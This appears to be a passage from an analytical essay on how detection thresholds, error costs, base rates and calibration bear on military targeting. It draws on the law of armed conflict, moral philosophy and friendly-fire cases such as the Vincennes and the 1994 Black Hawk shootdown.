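*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies this formula to a generic weapon system. In its example, targets make up 20 percent of the objects and the ratio of values is 2/3, so β* is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. If targets made up only 1 percent and the values stayed the same, β* would be 66, and the evidence for each target would have to be about 25 times as strong.

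The differences in the formula are the costs of the two errors. C_FP = V_TN − V_FP is how much worse it is to attack a non-target than to leave it alone, and C_FN = V_TP − V_FN is how much worse it is to leave a launcher alone than to attack it. With these substitutions, the condition for engaging becomes

*P* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

This form is common in machine learning, where the usual reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The base rate does not appear in the formula because *P* already reflects it. When launchers become rarer, a vehicle needs a higher score to reach a given probability, but the probability that justifies an attack stays the same.

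The weights given to the two kinds of error affect the threshold only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Choosing that ratio requires moral, legal and military judgment, because it can't be derived mathematically.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A well-known set of German credit data comes with a cost table in which refusing a good borrower costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank makes no loan in either case, so its cash flow is the same. A planner could easily make a similar mistake in targeting by counting the damage a launcher goes on to do as a cost of a miss, and also counting the prevention of that damage as a benefit of a hit. This counts the damage twice, which doubles C_FN and makes the threshold too low.

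### The threshold for 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles

To turn β* into a score, the force needs to know how the likelihood ratio rises with the score. For two normal curves of equal width, the threshold is

*c* = ln(β*)/*d′* + *d′*/2.

If a false engagement and a miss are equally bad, β* is 99. Its natural logarithm is 4.595, so the threshold is 4.595/3 + 1.5, or 3.03, slightly above the average launcher's score. At this threshold, the system flags about 49 launchers and 12 other vehicles, a precision of 80 percent, and misses 51 launchers. It makes 63 errors, compared with 668 at the halfway threshold and 100 for a system that never flags anything.

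If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss, β* is 990 and the threshold rises to 3.80. The system then flags about 21 launchers and, on average, fewer than one other vehicle. Its precision is 97 percent, but it misses 79 launchers.

| Cost of a false engagement | Probability needed to engage | Score threshold | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
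| 1/99 of a miss | 1% | 1.50 | 93 | 661 | 12% |
| 1/10 of a miss | 9% | 2.26 | 77 | 117 | 40% |
| Same as a miss | 50% | 3.03 | 49 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 times a miss | 91% | 3.80 | 21 | 0.7 | 97% |

The top row shows the halfway threshold. A force that attacked everything above it would be acting as if missing one launcher were as bad as attacking 99 vehicles that were not lawful targets. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this kind of calculation reverse engineering. Anyone who knows the threshold, the base rate and the score distributions can work out how bad a missed target would have to be, relative to a mistaken attack, to justify that threshold. The people who chose the threshold may never have made that comparison and may have kept a default setting.

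The halfway threshold could still be reasonable for choosing which vehicles an analyst should look at, because a false alarm wastes only the analyst's time. In the formula, the harm assigned to each kind of error depends on the action that follows the flag, so a threshold that suits a list of leads may be far too low for a list of targets.

Precision is also different from the probability needed to engage. When a false alarm and a missed launcher are treated as equally bad, 80 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers, but a vehicle that just passes the threshold has only a 50 percent chance of being one. Vehicles with very high scores raise the average. A commander who hears "80 percent precision" and assumes that each proposed target is 80 percent certain will be too confident about those near the threshold.

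A threshold that is right for one ratio of losses can be harmful for another. If a missed launcher counts as one unit of loss and a false engagement as ten, never attacking anything produces a loss of 100 units. Attacking everything above 3.03, the best threshold when the two errors count equally, produces a loss of about 172 units, so the force would do better to switch the system off. The best threshold for the ten-to-one ratio, 3.80, produces a loss of 86 units, only 14 percent less than having no detector, even though this detector is rather good.

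Better discriminability helps much more. With equal costs and a *d′* of 4, the best threshold yields 80 launchers and 8 other vehicles, so the system makes fewer errors of both kinds. When targets are rare, it is best to act on very few of a mediocre detector's detections. With the same costs and a *d′* of 2, the best threshold yields only 10 launchers and 5 other vehicles.

### A threshold tuned on the wrong mix

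Developers often set the threshold without the formula. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a common method, which is to try many thresholds on a set of labeled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works well if the examples contain the same share of targets as the data seen in the field.

Suppose the developer's test set has 10,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are launchers, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The best threshold for that set is about 2.23. The system flags 779 launchers and 115 other vehicles, so the developer reports a precision of 87 percent. The force then uses the same threshold in an area where only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers. The system flags 78 launchers and 127 other vehicles, and precision falls to 38 percent.

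The system is the same in both places, with a hit rate of 78 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. But the threshold is now too low, and the system makes 149 errors, more than the 100 it would make if it never flagged anything. Increasing the threshold to 3.03 raises precision to 80 percent, but the system then misses 29 more launchers.

The mistake can also distort comparisons between systems. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested two models on medical data in which the condition was more common than in the training data. In the diabetes data, its share rose from 21 to about 50 percent. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, one model scored higher on F1, which combines the hit rate and precision. The advantage disappeared once the other model could use a better threshold. A military buyer who compares two targeting systems at a fixed cutoff could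 likewise choose the one whose threshold happened to suit the test.

Cazares recommends testing on items representative of those the system will meet in operation. For the launchers, that would mean collecting 99 other vehicles for every launcher, and the test would be out of date as soon as the base rate changed. Testers can instead measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on whatever mix is convenient, then calculate the threshold for the base rate the force expects. This method assumes that the mix of classes changes but the examples within each class look the same as before, which is how *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines prevalence shift. If the trucks in the new area look different from the trucks in the test, the false-alarm rate may change too, and the calculated threshold will be wrong.

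### When a confidence score is a probability

A rule such as "engage above 91 percent" also requires the score on the screen to be a real probability. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, define a calibrated score as one that matches observed frequencies, so nine in ten of the vehicles scored 0.9 should turn out to be launchers. Many classifiers rank vehicles sensibly without meeting this standard. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that the cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking.

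A calibrated detector can still be useless. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast that gives every case the same probability can be perfectly calibrated. A system that labeled all 10,000 vehicles "1 percent" would be right about how common launchers are but would not help anyone find one. For the engagement decision, a system only needs to be right about which side of the threshold each vehicle's probability falls on. If the force engages above 91 percent, scoring a vehicle at 20 percent when its true probability is 40 percent would not change the decision.

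Overconfidence near the threshold changes decisions. Major General Simpson considered the experimental Air Force program's overconfidence more worrying than its low accuracy, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Under the formula, if 25 percent of the program's detections are real targets, attacking is justified only when a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false engagement. At the 90 percent the program reported, attacking is justified when a miss is at least one-ninth as harmful. If the true ratio is between one-ninth and three, an operator who believed the program's confidence would attack when the real odds did not justify it.

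*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns about overconfident probabilities and favors letting a system pass doubtful cases to a person instead of making it decide every case.

A classifier's scores are no longer calibrated when the base rate changes, as in the earlier example, where a score of 90 percent corresponded to a real probability of 8 percent. Elkan proved a general formula for the correction, which multiplies the classifier's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. The base-rate odds are 1 to 9 in the developer's test set and 1 to 99 in the field, so the odds for every score must be divided by 11. A vehicle then needs a score of about 92 percent to have a 50 percent probability of being a real target.

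### The far tail

The calculations so far make the idealized assumption that the scores follow two normal curves of the same width. Kaivanto and Steel list about ten other families of curves that researchers have used in signal detection theory. The choice of family matters little near the middle of the distribution but more in the tails. When targets are rare, the best threshold lies far out in the upper tail of the non-targets' scores, where developers usually have very few examples.

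Suppose the scores of the other vehicles are spread 20 percent more widely than the developer believed. At the halfway threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 6.7 to 10.6 percent, which a modest test would probably reveal. At the strict threshold of 3.80, the number of false alarms rises more than tenfold, from 0.7 to almost 8, and precision drops from 97 to 73 percent. A test on 100 trucks could not detect this, because the developer expected only one false alarm in about 13,800 vehicles.

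The tail may also contain a group of look-alikes. Suppose that 50 of the 9,900 other vehicles are long fuel tankers that the image model cannot distinguish from launchers, so their scores follow the same distribution as the launchers' scores. At a threshold of 3.03, the tankers add 24 false alarms, and precision falls from 80 to 57 percent. Raising the threshold to 3.80 raises precision only to 65 percent. No threshold can be expected to raise it above 67 percent, because there are only two launchers for every tanker and the same share of each scores above any threshold.

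If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss, a vehicle needs a 91 percent probability of being a launcher before the force attacks it. No image score can now provide that, so the force should not attack anything on this score alone. It might not discover this problem in testing, because about 60 percent of random samples of 100 non-launchers would contain no tankers. The force needs evidence that separates tankers from launchers, such as radio signals or longer observation of what the vehicle does, because changing the threshold will not help.

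## What each kind of error costs, and who decides

A force that considers a false engagement ten times as bad as a miss needs a 91 percent probability that the target is real before it attacks. Testing the software can't establish whether ten is the right ratio, because that depends on what the force loses by holding fire and on who dies if the identification is wrong, and both change from one mission to the next.

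### A planned strike and a ship under attack

Suppose officers are planning a strike on a man they believe to be a militant, and they consider killing a civilian five times as bad as losing a militant for good. Under the threshold formula, they should attack only if they are at least 83 percent sure he is a militant (5/6). But holding fire today rarely means losing him for good. If they have a 90 percent chance of finding him again next week, waiting is only a tenth as bad as losing him for good, and they need to be at least 98 percent sure to attack now (5/5.1). They can also use the week to gather more evidence.

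A ship's crew may have no second chance, because a missile that appears on radar 27 kilometers away and flies at 300 meters per second arrives in 90 seconds. The losses on the USS Stark and the Iranian airliner allow a rough estimate of how sure the crew should be before firing, if every death counts equally and a missile the crew ignores will kill 37 sailors. If the object could only be a missile or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the crew should be at least 89 percent sure it is a missile (290/327). If the only alternative to a missile is a friendly two-seat fighter, like the one the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024, 5 percent is enough (2/39).

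No fixed threshold works for both missions. With a threshold of 90 percent, the officers planning the strike would attack on too little evidence. The ship's crew would not fire at an object with a 40 percent chance of being a missile and a 60 percent chance of being a fighter, even though holding fire would lead to about 15 deaths on average and firing to about 1. With a threshold of 5 percent, the crew would do better, but the officers would attack people who were 19 times as likely to be civilians as militants.

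The certainty the United States requires before an attack has varied with the mission. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) reports that ground troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" about a target. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" about the target and near certainty that no noncombatants would be hurt.

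### What the law requires when there is doubt

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. Three provisions deal with doubt:

- Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.
- Under Article 52(3), attackers who are in doubt must presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use.
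- Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, meaning something they may lawfully attack.

Article 52(3) may not protect a truck. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two West Point law professors, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that means of transport fall outside it. Schmitt and Schauss, however, think doubt can rule out an attack on such objects too. Either way, the driver, as a person, has the protection of Article 50, and the force must still do what it feasibly can to verify that the vehicle is a launcher.

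None of these articles gives a numerical threshold for doubt. Schmitt and Schauss report that delegates to the drafting conference debated how to make the rule clearer to soldiers but left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled. They argue that it can't mean any doubt at all, because states have always attacked targets they weren't completely sure of. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt" and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In its guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells attackers to consider the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistake would do to their own forces and to protected people. Much the same factors determine the threshold in the formula. There is wide agreement that speculation alone never justifies an attack.

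From 2015 until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that attackers had any legal duty to presume civilian status, partly on the ground that enemies would exploit such a rule by hiding among civilians. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Those who decide on an attack must judge in "good faith" whether the target is a military objective. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, explains that this means they must honestly and genuinely believe it is one. The DoD Manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What counts as reasonable depends on the time available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage, and an attack can go ahead despite some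 doubt.

It is unclear how much the new presumption changes. Nasu and Watts object that it is broader than the treaty's, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt, and that it in effect requires soldiers to treat their whole environment as civilian. The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders can still act "at the speed of relevance". *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) finds that the revision creates confusion about how to implement it.

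When targets are rare, the presumption is also statistically sound. It is harder to say what evidence overcomes it. A flag from the search system "indicates" a launcher in the ordinary sense of the word, but at the halfway threshold most flagged vehicles are not launchers.

### Precautions at every stage

Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets covers every decision that affects the chance of attacking a civilian, although discussions of verification usually focus on an analyst's check just before an attack. Otherwise, careless work at one stage could lawfully undo careful work at another. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because the attackers had mistaken it for another building, not because anyone had decided that an embassy was a lawful target.

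| Stage | What someone decides | A possible precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects may lawfully be attacked | Check the legal status of the whole class |
| Choice of method | Whether people, software or both will sort them | Use the slower method if it makes fewer mistakes |
| Choice of features | Which signs count as evidence, and how many are enough | Measure how often the signs point to civilians |
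| Classification | Whether this person or object belongs to the class | Have the operator check something the software didn't use |
| Identification and location | Whether the person or object at this place is the one selected | Require a closer match to a face or phone |

The choice of features matters most when targets look like everyone else. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an enemy force, and a uniform is only a sign of that, which Wolf calls a proxy feature. Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine weaker proxies. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used proxies that included frequent changes of phone and membership in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Many civilians have one or two of these features, so someone has to decide how many are enough.

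In Wolf's example, a person who has every feature on the list is a target with 99 percent probability, but only half of all targets have every feature. Lowering the requirement to 90 percent of the features would catch more targets, but also more civilians. Wolf writes that commanders must quantify the two effects and balance them.

To do this, they need to know which error rate a figure refers to, such as the 10 percent reported for Lavender. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets that the system flags, but in this example uses the term for the share of flags that are wrong.

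Overall precision can also hide what a looser standard adds. If relaxing the standard adds 20 launchers and 10 trucks to a list of 50 launchers and 1 truck, precision is still 86 percent. But a third of the added vehicles are trucks, and whoever decides whether to relax the standard should base the decision on that fraction.

In Wolf's reading, Article 57 requires only "feasible" precautions, so a state may consider military drawbacks such as delay, extra staff and missed targets, but it must take a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs them. A state may never attack civilians intentionally, however burdensome it is to spare them. Halving the number of mistakes does much more good when 2 in 10 proposed targets are wrong than when 1 in 100 are, so a precaution that causes the same delay might be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second. Applying this test requires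 measuring how often the system is wrong, so Wolf lists that measurement as the first precaution in choosing features.

The test also requires a fair estimate of the military disadvantages. Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue in *Law as "Friction"* that assessments treating legal compliance only as a constraint systematically misjudge its effects. A check that delays a strike may also prevent a missile from being wasted on a truck, so a planner who counts only the delay will reject too many checks.

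### Should doubt have a number?

Schmitt and Schauss argue in detail that the acceptable level of doubt should vary with the stakes. Attackers are never certain, and the law lets them act despite some doubt. The law on collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, already permits more harm when the military advantage is greater. Misidentifying a target is another way of harming civilians, so they conclude that the acceptable doubt should also rise with the target's value.

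They express this as an inequality, in which an attack is justified when

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH.

V_DE is the value of the effect the commander wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight given to harming civilians through misidentification, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. P_DE is the product of the probability that the target is correctly identified, the probability that the weapon destroys it, and a measure of how closely its destruction is tied to the desired effect. P_UH is the probability of misidentification multiplied by the probability that the weapon does its damage.

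If the weapon is equally likely to work in both cases and destroying the target is sure to have the desired effect, the inequality becomes

*P*/(1 − *P*) > V_UH/V_DE,

where *P* is the probability that the identification is correct. This is the threshold formula again, with the costs of the two errors renamed. The extra term for the desired effect is useful, though. Suppose that killing an insurgent commander has only half the desired effect because a deputy will soon take over. The odds of a correct identification then have to be twice as high. If V_UH and V_DE were equal, the required probability would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

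But Schmitt and Schauss don't want anyone to put numbers into their formula, because they think the value of an attack can't be stated mathematically. They offer the formula only as a way of thinking. Geoffrey Corn, another law professor they discuss, uses verbal standards borrowed from American search-and-seizure law. Under his standards, "reasonable suspicion" is enough to attack regular enemy troops and equipment, while an attack on an unconventional target far from active fighting requires something like "clear and convincing" proof.

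Other writers distrust numbers because of what they leave out. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) criticizes targeting systems for representing only what sensors can measure and ignoring why people are where they are. A probability may also not show how much evidence supports it. A single blurred image and a week of observation might both suggest a 60 percent chance that a man is a fighter, but the second estimate is far less likely to change with the next piece of evidence.

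These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 91.3 percent, but they are weaker reasons for having no figure at all. A commander can weigh each case without naming a probability, but software that flags targets has to compare a score with a cutoff, and someone must choose that cutoff. The estimate often doesn't need to be precise. If the evidence puts the probability between 60 and 85 percent and the mission requires 91, the force should hold fire because the whole range is below the requirement.

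A deeper moral objection would apply even if every number were exact. Suppose that each launcher the force leaves alone will kill 20 people on average, and that each of the other vehicles has 2 people in it. If all lives count equally, a mistaken attack is a tenth as bad as a miss, so the force should attack any vehicle with at least a 9 percent chance of being a launcher. The previous section's table shows that it would then attack 77 launchers and 117 other vehicles. The attacks would save 1,540 people and kill 234 who should have been left alone.

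*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) rejects this kind of reasoning. It criticizes a "Balancing Approach" for ignoring the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. Balancing can therefore permit soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Haque's alternative is deontological, meaning that it treats some acts as wrong even when they lead to a better result. Under it, soldiers may never intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant.

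Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires also depends on the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss describe an example in which a soldier sees three armed men. If the men are about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief that they are insurgents is enough. If they threaten about as many people as the soldier would kill, the soldier must be reasonably confident that they are insurgents. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced. A planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat almost always requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers must either accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty or hold fire.

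*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually read as more likely than not. It rejects Haque's further adjustment for the difference between killing and letting die, because the minimum already reflects the relevant values and the adjustment would count them twice. It adds that the difference would matter little anyway where combatants have special duties to one another.

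Requiring a probability above 50 percent for each vehicle would raise the score threshold from 2.26 to 3.03. The force would then attack 49 launchers and 12 other vehicles. Compared with the lower threshold, this would spare 105 more non-launchers with 210 people in them, but it would also leave 28 more launchers alone, and those would kill 560 people. Anyone who rejects this result has to accept attacks on vehicles that are probably not launchers.

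Haque (2013) also argues, in *Killing with Discrimination*, that it is intrinsically wrong to use a weapon that is more likely to strike civilians than combatants. By that test, it would be wrong for a force to let the search system choose its targets at a threshold of 2.26, where only 40 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law, which itself balances military necessity against humanity. This is only partly convincing because, as Wolf notes, no military advantage can legally justify an intentional attack on civilians. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe a mistake. Schmitt and Schauss count the death of a misidentified civilian as "unintended harm", much like the death of a bystander. Haque argues that the soldier meant to kill that particular person and was wrong only about who the person was. Haque's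 description seems closer to what happens when an operator approves a name on a list.

The ship is a harder case for a strict minimum. If an object has a 40 percent chance of being a missile and is otherwise an aircraft with two aviators aboard, a crew that may fire only at what is probably a missile must hold fire. It then accepts about 15 expected deaths to avoid about 1. The rule in Haque's 2012 article is for people rather than objects, so it may not apply to the crew's decision. Boothby has written elsewhere that an object's "dubious character" may be enough to justify attacking it in the face of a surprise attack.

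### Who sets the ratio

In the vehicle search, lowering the threshold from 3.80 to 3.03 adds 28 launchers and about 11 other vehicles to the target list. If each of the other vehicles carries 2 people and the force attacks everything on the list, about 22 more people in those vehicles die. An engineer could make the change by editing one number in a settings file. Whoever chooses that number is deciding how many such deaths are acceptable, even if the setting is labeled "sensitivity".

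Developers often make the first choice. The law professor Charles Trumbull wrote *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) for them and for the officials who set performance requirements. He imagines an autonomous weapon that identifies enemy armored vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle. If it found every vehicle in an area with 20 armored vehicles and 50 school buses, it would attack about 20 armored vehicles and 5 buses.

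Trumbull proposes letting commanders control when and where the weapon operates. They could launch it at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. These limits reduce both the number of buses the weapon encounters and the harm from attacking one, without changing the detector or its threshold. Commanders can set them only if the developers built in those controls and someone tested the weapon on buses.

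Commanders are responsible for deciding whether to attack, but they can't judge a tradeoff they don't know about. A list of proposed targets doesn't show whether the software weighted a false engagement ten times as heavily as a miss or a tenth as heavily. Boothby takes the provisional view that for automated systems, the duty of good faith also applies to the people who buy, test, develop and install them. On that view, a developer could not in good faith leave a threshold at its default without asking how it will affect errors in the field.

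Lawyers and policy officials influence the ratio by deciding how much certainty to demand beyond the legal minimum. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers preparing for large-scale war. They favor operational speed and institutional discretion over extensive civilian-protection norms, though they do not reject the law. If they prevail, policies like "near certainty" will probably be among the first dropped, leaving only the legal minimum, which nobody has defined numerically.

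The Pentagon has also lost many of the people whose job was to argue for giving weight to civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection program against the advice of senior officers. They also report that U.S. forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the cuts include a records database, and that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Without good records of past mistakes, a force can't tell how much harm its thresholds have caused.

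Demand for targets can set the threshold without anyone discussing it, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender. Suppose a commander wants 100 targets a day from the vehicle search, and staff take the highest-scoring vehicles. The first day's list contains about 63 launchers and 37 other vehicles. If they continue down the same ranking on the second day, the next 100 contain about 15 launchers and 85 other vehicles. The last few attacks would be justified only if a missed launcher were about ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, so the quota implies that ratio even though nobody chose it.

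In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Articles of War, 2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett warn that military AI is optimized to nominate targets rather than to reduce civilian harm, so it may produce more targets without making them more accurate. A fast pace may also change what counts as reasonable. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 attacks in the first 96 hours of recent operations, with 2,000 of the targets generated by Grok, xAI's language model. They argue that if that pace becomes normal, a check that takes an hour may no longer seem "feasible", which would loosen the legal standard without changing its wording.

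Woodcock and Dorsey's main example is the U.S. strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. AI systems reportedly helped with the operation, but they think the underlying fault was old intelligence. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate targets every three to five years, that records had gone much longer without review, and that leaders considered this acceptable. The Pentagon had issued no official statement by mid-July.

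The analyst's account is testimony, not an official finding, and a legal judgment may take a long time. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack kills civilians. But if the account is right, the officials who left the database out of date had accepted a higher risk of attacking civilians years before anyone chose that day's targets.

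## What the record of friendly fire shows

Armed forces usually investigate attacks on their own people more thoroughly than attacks on foreign civilians, so friendly fire is the best-documented kind of false engagement. Investigators have explained, sometimes minute by minute, how trained crews with expensive equipment came to fire on the wrong aircraft. The statistics are less useful because they count casualties and leave out correct decisions.

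### A share of casualties is not an error rate

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. This seemed extraordinarily high because military writers had long used a rule of thumb of 2 percent, which the Office of Technology Assessment concluded was wrong. In the few earlier campaigns where detailed surveys had recorded what caused each casualty, the share was always much higher than 2 percent.

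| Survey | Share of deaths from friendly fire | Share of wounded from friendly fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | at least 10% | not calculated |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 24% | 15% |

These figures are rough. The Vietnam survey gives a minimum, because it counts only injuries from four types of weapon that almost nobody but the Americans and their allies had. On Bougainville, doctors attributed 24 percent of the 91 deaths they studied by autopsy to friendly fire, compared with 15 percent in the survey as a whole. Some of the apparent increase in 1991 came from better evidence. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could recognize mistakes they would have missed in an earlier war.

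The larger problem is that friendly fire's share of combat deaths depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. In 1991, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and the Iraqis killed 113, so the share was about 24 percent. Had the Iraqis killed ten times as many, it would have been 3 percent, and had they killed a tenth as many, about 76 percent. American crews would have made the same identification mistakes in all three cases. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, by any absolute measure, friendly fire was no worse in the Gulf than in previous wars.

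The opposite distortion appeared at the Army's National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles with lasers that record who "shot" whom. Friendly direct fire accounted for about 1 percent of the vehicles that visiting units lost. But the resident opposing force trained on the same ground all year and was very good, so visiting units lost many vehicles to it. Those losses increased the total, which made friendly fire a smaller share of it.

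Friendly fire's share of losses depends as much on which aircraft are counted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran as of early October. Friendly fire accounts for 3 of the 81, or 4 percent. All 3 were F-15E fighters, and only one other F-15E on the list was destroyed, so friendly fire accounts for three-quarters of the F-15Es destroyed.

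Some analysts prefer to compare deaths from friendly fire with enemy deaths. At least 20,000 Iraqis were killed in 1991, so the ratio for that war is below 0.2 percent. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, considers this comparison more appropriate in a war between equals, where relative losses help decide who wins. When victory is not in doubt and the question is how many of a force's own people will die, friendly fire's share of that force's casualties is more informative. Neither figure measures how well crews tell friends from enemies.

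Investigators could calculate the false-alarm rate for friends if they knew how many friendly objects crews examined and how many of those they attacked. They could also divide attacks on friends by all attacks to find how often a decision to fire was wrong. Data for either rate are rarely available from real wars, but exercises sometimes provide them. At the National Training Center, 3.6 percent of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anyone, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit anyone hit friendly forces.

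Better identification would not have prevented all of these mistakes. An analysis of 83 mock battles found 18 cases in which vehicles had fired on friends. In half of them, the victim was inside a friendly formation with no enemy nearby, so knowing where the other unit was would have been enough. In a third, the shooter needed to know the location of a single friendly vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and only an IFF device could have helped. These fractions do not measure the value of each remedy, because several remedies can prevent the same mistake. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF alone eliminated fratricide.

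### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled trip to Dubai. Both airliners and military jets used the airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Airliners crossed the Gulf every day, so an aircraft climbing out of Bandar Abbas was quite likely to be one. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. That code was not conclusive, because a military jet can send one too.

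The crew had reason to expect an attack, because the ship was already in a battle and intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Then a sailor reported a military transponder code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the IFF equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on. After the crew labeled the airliner an F-14, some of them reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously fitted the data to what they expected.

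Suppose the odds that an aircraft is a fighter start at 1 to 20, a military code multiplies them by 10, and a descent toward the ship multiplies them by 20. By Bayes' rule, the code alone raises the probability of a fighter to 33 percent. The code and the descent together raise it to 91 percent, just above the 89 percent that the previous section estimated a crew should require when the alternative is an airliner. But multiplying by both numbers is valid only if the reports are independent. If operators reported a descent because they had already heard "F-14", multiplying by both counts the same mistake twice.

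The crew could have corrected the mistake from the altitude on the ship's own displays, and an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew also sent radio warnings, but mostly on a military emergency frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear, so the pilots' failure to answer was very weak evidence of who they were.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24 Hind gunships. According to the EurAsian Times, they made this mistake after IFF queries had failed and they had tried to identify the helicopters by eye.

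Coalition aircraft made up nearly all the traffic in the zone. General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that coalition crews had flown there for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. But the F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft entered the zone each day until fighters had checked it. If that had been true, any helicopter already there would have been suspect. In fact, Army helicopters regularly entered before the fighters, so the pilots had the wrong base rate for helicopters they found there on arrival.

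IFF then seemed to support their belief. The helicopters were sending the code for flights outside the zone, while the fighters were checking for the code used inside it. The lead pilot also tried the encrypted mode and got only a brief friendly response. The pilots flew past for a closer look, but the Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, which have stubby wings.

The wingman should have been a second, independent check, but he had already heard the leader call the helicopters Hinds by the time he looked. He reported seeing two helicopters without confirming their type, and the leader took this as agreement. The crew of a radar plane controlling the airspace had earlier been in contact with the Black Hawks but did not stop the attack. A later review by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, summarized in *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), found a chain of failures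 in command, communication, coordination and identification.

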